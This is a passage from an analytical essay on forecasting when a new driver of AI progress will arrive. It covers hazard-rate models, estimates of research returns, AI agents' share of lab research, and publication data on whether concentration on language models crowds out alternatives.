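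Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly labour and compute depend on each other. Later work by Whitfill and Wu shows why this is hard to estimate. According to Ho and Whitfill, that study finds that labour can replace compute if experiments don't need to grow with the largest models, but is a very poor replacement if they do. The second finding is the relevant one for a driver whose advantage appears only at scale.

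AI progress could become self-sustaining even with a fixed supply of compute, since AI systems can also take over tasks that people now do. In Karthik Tadepalli's model, published by GovAI as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), this happened in 49% of simulations with compute and human labour both fixed. Tadepalli estimates that AI is probably becoming capable of new tasks fast enough to sustain progress, but that its efficiency on tasks already automated is improving at a rate very close to the threshold. Uncertainty about that rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

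Expert opinion is another possible source of evidence. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with half as many researchers, or if the cost of computing had fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold. The research equation implies surprisingly small losses. With an r of 0.96 and the growth rates above, having half as many researchers would have left software about two and a half months behind by the end of the decade. With the same spending, the smaller fall in computing costs would have provided a quarter as much compute by then and left software at most ten months behind. These losses are only about 2% and 8% of ten years' progress because the inputs would still have grown very quickly.

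Someone who expects a much larger loss may doubt the equation or be thinking of more than software. Less compute would also have meant smaller training runs, which contribute to AI progress directly. The answers are therefore hard to convert into a value of λ.

### AI systems as research labour

The number of human researchers is no longer a good measure of research labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

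An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which may produce much more or much less than a person does in eight hours. OpenAI doesn't publish a conversion rate. If an agent-workday produced as much as a human one, total labour would be 4.1 times the human labour alone, and effective effort would rise by 60% with compute fixed. If it produced a tenth as much, effective effort would rise by 9%.

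OpenAI's other figures suggest that people still direct much of the work. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a very small share of the agents' output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown greatly.

Anthropic instead measures the share of work done by AI, which can't be compared directly with OpenAI's running time. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws on METR's November assessment of Anthropic and concludes that AI is already speeding up research much more than expected.

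A better researcher can also get more out of the same compute. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* by separating experiment design from programming. An AI model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent carried out the experiments in every run. The test had eight open-ended research tasks, including choosing training data and making models resistant to malicious prompts. Each run could use 40 hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

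Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the baseline needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model's average run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The advantage of leading models over the baseline has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This matters for the bottleneck because better experimental choices work like extra compute. In the cost-share formula, multiplying compute by 2.3 raises effective effort by 74%. Applying that figure to a whole laboratory assumes that its researchers choose experiments no better than the best experts in the test, and that larger projects work the same way.

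The tasks gave quick feedback and had answers that were easy to check. The models also received a fixed research problem, while a search for a new driver requires choosing the problem too. The quality of the final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. This trend can differ from the trend in speed because scores often rise slowly late in a run, so a slightly better researcher may reach a given score much sooner. Final quality is probably the better guide to new drivers, which have to go beyond what experts already achieve.

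A forecaster also needs to know how much each gain in AI capability adds to research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this as the hardest part of the feedback loop to measure. It proposes estimating the effect by multiplying the share of research costs that goes on running AI systems by the value of better systems relative to more copies. If the share were 10% and a 1% gain in capability were worth 2% more copies, that gain would raise effective effort by 0.2%. Nobody has a reliable figure for the relative value of better systems.

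### From steady improvement to the hazard

It would be tempting to put these estimates of λ and β straight into the hazard formula, h = c × E^λ × K^(−φ). But β measures the effect of the quality already reached, while φ measures the effect of the effort already spent. The relation between them is clearest when λ is 1. Solving the research equation then gives

A^β = β × K

apart from a constant left over from the start of the field. The growth rate of quality is therefore

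g_A = (1/β) × E/K

The logarithmic clock assumes that every 1% improvement has the same small chance of bringing a new driver. Under that assumption, the hazard is proportional to E/K, so φ is 1 for any β. A smaller β raises the constant c, because the same effort produces more improvement, but it does not slow the hazard's decline after effort stops growing.

Confusing β and φ can cause a large error. In the running example, where effort levels off after growing at 0.5 a year, a forecaster who used the chip estimate of β, 0.2, for φ would expect the hazard to fall from 0.2 to 0.16 in five years. With φ at 1, it falls to 0.06. Using the AI software estimate of 1.01 would give almost the right answer, but only by coincidence.

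The assumption about equal chances may also be wrong. Growth in software quality combines the gains from transitions with the gains from refining each driver, so the same growth rate is compatible with very different hazards. Suppose software quality grows at 1.1 a year and half of that growth comes from transitions. If each transition makes software three times as efficient, one arrives every two years on average. The average wait is about four years if each makes it ten times as efficient, and more than eight years if each makes it 100 times as efficient.

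The size of that half is uncertain. Estimates of the transformer's share of past efficiency gains range from about 20% to 72%. Training efficiency is also a poor measure of some drivers. For example, the amount of training computation saved captures little of what reasoning training added.

If transitions contribute a constant share of progress and stay the same size on average, however, the hazard is proportional to the growth rate. Chips improved at a steady rate while research effort rose 18-fold, which then implies that the hazard was constant and that λ and φ were about equal. For the US economy, research productivity fell by about 5.3% a year while effort grew by 4.3%, so the growth rate of productivity fell by about 1% a year. That implies a net elasticity, λ − φ, of about −0.2, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 from counts of basic innovations. All of these estimates are much closer to 0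 than to 1.

Automated research could make a constant hazard a poor forecast, since research effort might grow much faster than before. But a new driver also takes time to test. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that AI progress can't approach infinity at a finite date unless the time for each round of self-improvement quickly approaches zero. The hazard of a transition can be high without becoming infinite, but long training runs would limit how quickly one driver could follow another, even with unlimited research labour.

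Ho and Whitfill suggest measuring the effect of compute directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Random budgets would avoid the problem that funders often spend more when a breakthrough looks close. A trial could measure the returns on small improvements within months, but it would need many teams and several years to observe even a few new drivers.

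Restrictions imposed for other reasons may not work as natural experiments on research effort, because laboratories can move their resources elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of security concerns. Computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week, but computing for other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop, so total effort barely changed.

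## Publication data on whether the current driver crowds out its successor

Estimates of research returns treat effort as a single quantity. They count ten thousand people working on one question the same as ten thousand people working on ten thousand questions. If the first group is less likely to find a new driver, the hazard depends on the variety of research as well as its amount. One way to add this to the hazard formula is

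h = c × E^λ × K^(−φ) × V^δ

where V is some measure of variety and δ is the percentage rise in the hazard from one percent more variety. With λ and δ both at 1, a field that doubled its yearly effort while its variety halved would gain nothing from the extra effort.

Economists have reasons to expect too little variety, even apart from the replacement effect. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) describe a model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers choose between improving the dominant technology and maintaining an alternative. In the model, most choose the dominant one, even when society would benefit from the alternative. Klinger and colleagues also found that the range of topics in AI preprints had stopped widening, and that research involving companies was narrower but more influential than academic research.

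Lu and colleagues suspect that a field that converges on one method may be depleting the ideas its next method will need, because researchers build new methods by recombining ideas that the current one has not absorbed. Researchers can return to a neglected topic in a year or two, but a field that has stopped producing varied ideas would take longer to recover.

### Concentration since 2017

Lu and colleagues analysed 7.2 million English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They extracted the ten most distinctive words from each abstract and counted how often each word appeared each year. They summarised the counts with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every word appears equally often and close to 1 if a few words account for nearly all occurrences. The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. The deep-learning boom that began in 2012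 had produced no such rise. Citations also became more concentrated, with their Gini coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

Lu and colleagues also assigned 3.7 million authors to AI, systems or theory according to where each published most in a given year, and found 918,862 moves between these subfields. About 54% of the moves ended in AI, somewhat above the 40% to 50% expected if half of all papers were in AI and authors picked a subfield at random each year. The AI category includes recommender systems, fuzzy logic and robot path planning, so many of these moves had nothing to do with language models.

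They find that the chance of moving into AI peaks 31.8 years after a researcher's first publication. They therefore describe the typical mover as mid-career, but researchers at that point are about three decades into their careers.

The data on peer review are more limited. Across 73,089 reviews, reviewers' confidence in their judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues suspect that reviewers increasingly receive papers outside their expertise, which would make it harder to recognise a promising new method. All the reviews from before 2021 come from a single conference, and most of the other venues are included only from 2023 or 2024.

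### Counting the birth and death of ideas

Lu and colleagues track ideas over time by treating each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun is stable in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It is born when it first becomes stable and dies after three consecutive years without being stable, though it can come back later. The active ideas are the nouns that have been born and are not dead.

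The share of stable nouns that were new jumped around the arrival of AlexNet in 2012 and again around the transformer in 2017, and declined after each jump. To describe the number of active ideas, Lu and colleagues fit an S-curve:

active ideas = n₀ + M / (1 + exp(−r × (t − t₀)))

The curve rises from a baseline n₀ to a ceiling of n₀ + M, at a speed set by r, with its midpoint in year t₀. After a saturation year, they multiply it by a term that shrinks exponentially, which lets the number of ideas fall below the ceiling. They fit the curve separately to the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017. The ceiling rose each time, but the decline after saturation was modest for AlexNet and severe for the transformer. They conclude that stronger breakthroughs exhaust their ideas faster.

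They also see the number of active ideas starting to bend downwards in the era of large language models, before reaching a new ceiling. They caution that the period since 2022 is too short for a definitive claim.

The same caution should apply to the earlier periods. The full curve has six parameters, including the saturation year and the rate of decline, and there are only six yearly counts from 2012 to 2017. A curve that flexible can fit almost any six numbers. The most recent counts may also be too low. A noun is stable only if it appears in ten papers the following year, and the data come from a December 2025 snapshot, so 2024 is the last measurable year. Any 2025 papers that the catalogue had not yet added would lower the 2024 count.

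Single nouns are also a crude proxy for ideas. "Attention", "reasoning" and "feedback" were ordinary words long before they appeared in the names of AI methods, so the count would miss much of what was new about the transformer, RLHF and reasoning training, but it would include the name of a popular dataset as a birth. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with noun phrases, which should catch more of the new ideas. But the ten-paper threshold stays fixed as the field grows, so a word that appears in one abstract in 50,000 becomes stable once the field publishes 500,000 papers a year, even if nobody has had a new idea.

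The pattern extends beyond computer science. In structural biology, new ideas surged as cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, became precise enough for routine use. They were already declining when AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, set off a second, smaller rise. This makes it less likely that the cycle is unique to AI. But it also counts against the depletion argument, because the successor arrived while the field's own supply of new ideas was shrinking. AlphaFold came largely from outside structural biology, and AI could likewise borrow its next driver from another field.

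### From fewer new ideas to a lower hazard

Lu and colleagues do not estimate a hazard rate, and three breakthroughs give only two intervals between them. Both intervals lasted about five years, although attention was much more concentrated during the second. The five-event record used earlier shows no slowdown either, with two transitions in the seven years up to and including the transformer and three in the nine years since. Research effort grew enormously over the same period, which could have hidden a harmful effect of concentration, but the dates give no evidence of one.

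Work on alternatives can also grow while its share of attention falls. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 80,814 papers accepted at five leading AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. Fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords up to 2022, compared with 3,720 in 2025. But the total number of papers grew from 8,733 in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, so papers without the keyword nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to 16,080. Some of these surely use language models anyway, and others concern topics that could never produce a driver, but the resulting error would have to be very large for work on alternatives to have declined.

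The hazard therefore depends on whether V means the share of research on alternatives or the absolute amount. A small share of a huge field may be enough if a successor needs some minimum number of people working on it, but the share matters more if a new method also has to get the whole field's attention.

Concentration could even speed up some transitions. RLHF and reasoning training both built on large pre-trained transformers, so the thousands of people who had moved into language models were well placed to develop them. A method that needed a different architecture or kind of data would benefit much less. Every transition since 2017 has built on the transformer. We would expect this if concentration raised the hazard of similar successors and lowered the hazard of very different ones, but also if the transformer were simply very good.

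Publication data reveal little about the work most likely to settle whether the current driver crowds out its successor. The leading laboratories keep much of their research private, so Lu and colleagues would not see a secret search for alternatives or a decision to abandon one.

Lu and colleagues also worry that conferences are making the problem worse by requiring people who submit more papers to review more. In their simulation of 100 scientists, five prolific ones come to dominate the reviewing, and the accepted papers cluster around those five people's tastes. The simulation treats a paper's departure from its author's expertise as a stand-in for low quality, and it assumes that reviewers penalise departure from their own tastes 7.5 times as heavily. Lu and colleagues present the result as an illustration that the policy could backfire, and it is hard to conclude more from it.

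### Disruption in large fields

Broader evidence suggests that a field's size can itself slow its progress. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They argue that overloaded readers fall back on work they already know, and that new ideas arriving too quickly interfere with one another before any can spread. The correlation between the ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next is 0.25 when the field publishes 1,000 papers a year, and 0.74 when it publishes 100,000.

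New papers in large fields are also less likely to be disruptive. A disruptive paper is one that later authors cite without citing the work it built on. The last column of the table shows the number of papers multiplied by the share that rank in the most disruptive 5% overall.

| Papers per year in the field | Share that are disruptive | Share in the most disruptive 5% | Highly disruptive papers per year |
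| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

A field with a hundred times as many papers therefore produces about seven times as many highly disruptive ones. Returns appear to diminish steeply as a field grows, but there is no evidence here that a larger field produces fewer breakthroughs. The number of highly disruptive papers per year matters more than their share for forecasting new drivers, since one successful paper is enough.

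It is also uncertain whether a field's size causes the consensus. Chu and Evans's supplement discusses the possibility that a young field tries many approaches, settles on a fruitful one and then grows because of it, which would make size a result of the consensus. They find that size still matters after allowing for the passage of time, but they cannot rule this explanation out.

Deep learning may be an exception to the hypothesis that progress slows in large fields. The blog post *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021) finds the hypothesis plausible for theoretical ideas, but argues that a tool can still spread quickly if small laboratories can easily check that it works. The transformer spread this way. A method whose advantage appears only in very large training runs would spread less easily.

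### The dispute over falling disruptiveness

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents in every major field had become less disruptive over several decades. If the same were true of AI, it might point to a falling hazard. Their measure, in the form given by *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. A paper with an F of 60, a B of 20 and an R of 20 scores 0.4. The maximum is 1 and the minimum is −1.

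A paper with no recorded references scores 1 for disruptiveness as soon as anyone cites it. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that such papers drive the measured decline in disruptiveness, because databases more often lack the references of older papers. *Nature* published a version of the critique in August 2026. VUB, Holst's university, stated that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, although the published title says only that artefacts "can partially drive" it.

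Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reran the analysis with the critics' data and measure, leaving out every paper without references. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides, which cite nothing. Holst and colleagues had checked 100 papers listed without references and found that 93 had some. But of the 48 that also appeared in the database behind the original study, 45 had their references recorded correctly there.

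Given the reply, missing references probably do not explain the whole decline, though they may well have made it look larger. But even a real decline would be weak evidence about AI. INSEAD, where Park works, describes the result as breakthroughs making up a shrinking share of a rapidly growing literature, so the number of breakthroughs could still be constant or rising. Park and colleagues also mention several studies that found disruptiveness increasing in young or fast-changing fields, including AI.

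Larrègue and Gingras (2026) raise a more basic objection in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*. The objection seems right for drivers of AI progress. Researchers who write about reasoning training usually need to cite the language models it builds on, so a paper that introduced reasoning training would probably score as consolidating older work, despite the method's effect on capabilities.

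### Predicting which topics will surge

Khanbayov and Kurban tested whether publication patterns give advance warning of a surge in a topic. Their signal flags a topic only if it first reached three papers a year within the past three years, grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the two latest years, appeared at three of the five conferences, and has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

They applied these criteria to 223 topics as of 2022 and counted a surge if a topic's yearly papers at least tripled by 2025.

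| | Surged | Did not surge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged in 2022 | 19 | 52 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 |

About 27% of the flagged topics surged, compared with 7% of the unflagged topics and 13.5% overall. The signal flagged 19 of the 30 topics that surged, so it is informative, but nearly three in four of its warnings were false. Several of the false alarms, such as federated learning, which trains a model without gathering the data in one place, were growing fast in 2022 and then levelled off.

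The test is also easier to pass than it looks. The total number of papers grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, so a topic that tripled by 2025 increased its share of the field by only about a third. Some knowledge of the outcomes may also have shaped the test. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds using data up to 2021, but the historical cases that suggested the criteria included 3D Gaussian splatting, a scene representation method that took off in 2024.

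A surge in papers is also a much smaller event than a new driver, and it can come too late to be a warning. "Reasoning" was one of the strongest signals in the 2025 data, with papers rising from 47 to 216 in a year, but the transition had already come in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

The signal flags 126 topics in the 2025 data, and about 34 of them would surge if it stayed as accurate as before. The flagged topics include two possible successors to the current driver, world models and state-space models. Papers on world models rose from 10 to 40 in a year, and papers on state-space models rose from 11 to 42. Together these made up only 0.4% of all papers in 2025, but both topics grew faster than language-model research. The dominance of language models has evidently not stopped interest in alternatives from growing, though these two topics were flagged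 because they grew fast.

### Whether laboratories have alternatives in reserve

The best-known crowding-out argument comes from François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmark as a test of AI that memorisation cannot solve. In a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He argued that its success led laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room" by drawing in money and people that might have gone to other research.

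A delay of five to ten years would require a large fall in the hazard. If the method that leads to AGI would otherwise have had a hazard of 0.2 a year, the average wait for it would have been five years. To add five years to that wait, the hazard would have to fall by half, and to add ten, it would have to fall to a third of its original level. Chollet gave no measurement of such a fall, and his claim is hard to test because nobody can observe what those researchers would have found. Reasoning models appeared three months after the interview, so at least one important new driver arrived despite the focus on language models.

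People inside the field describe the same pressure. In a talk covered by VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers*, Llion Jones, a co-author of the transformer paper, suggested that even researchers on million-dollar salaries may feel they have to prove their worth with easy results. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that the dominance of language models narrows the search for other approaches, though it grants that shared tools and benchmarks make that dominance understandable. These accounts are good evidence about incentives, but they don't show how much the hazard has changed.

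Scott Alexander replies, in the Astral Codex Ten post on new paradigms, that laboratories already have alternatives available and will try them if scaling stalls. On this view, concentrating research on the current driver delays the search for a successor without damaging it.

There is some historical evidence that ideas can survive decades of neglect. Klinger and colleagues note that researchers had introduced many of the key concepts of deep learning by the 1980s but could not use them at scale until suitable hardware and data arrived in the 2010s. In structural biology, Lu and colleagues found that AlphaFold revived dormant ideas more than it created new ones. If neglected ideas survive this well, a field can narrow for years without losing what it needs for its next driver.

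Even if the successor's idea has already been published, somebody has to get it running on current hardware, fix what breaks and show that it improves with scale. A laboratory that has put nearly all its people on language models may have few who know how. The transformer, RLHF and reasoning training each took between two and five years to go from publication to dominance, even without a stall to recover from. Laboratories now have far more computing power, which should shorten the wait, but Alexander's estimate of a few months would still be unusually fast. It is more plausible if laboratories have been quietly testing alternatives, but we can't tell from their publications whether they have.
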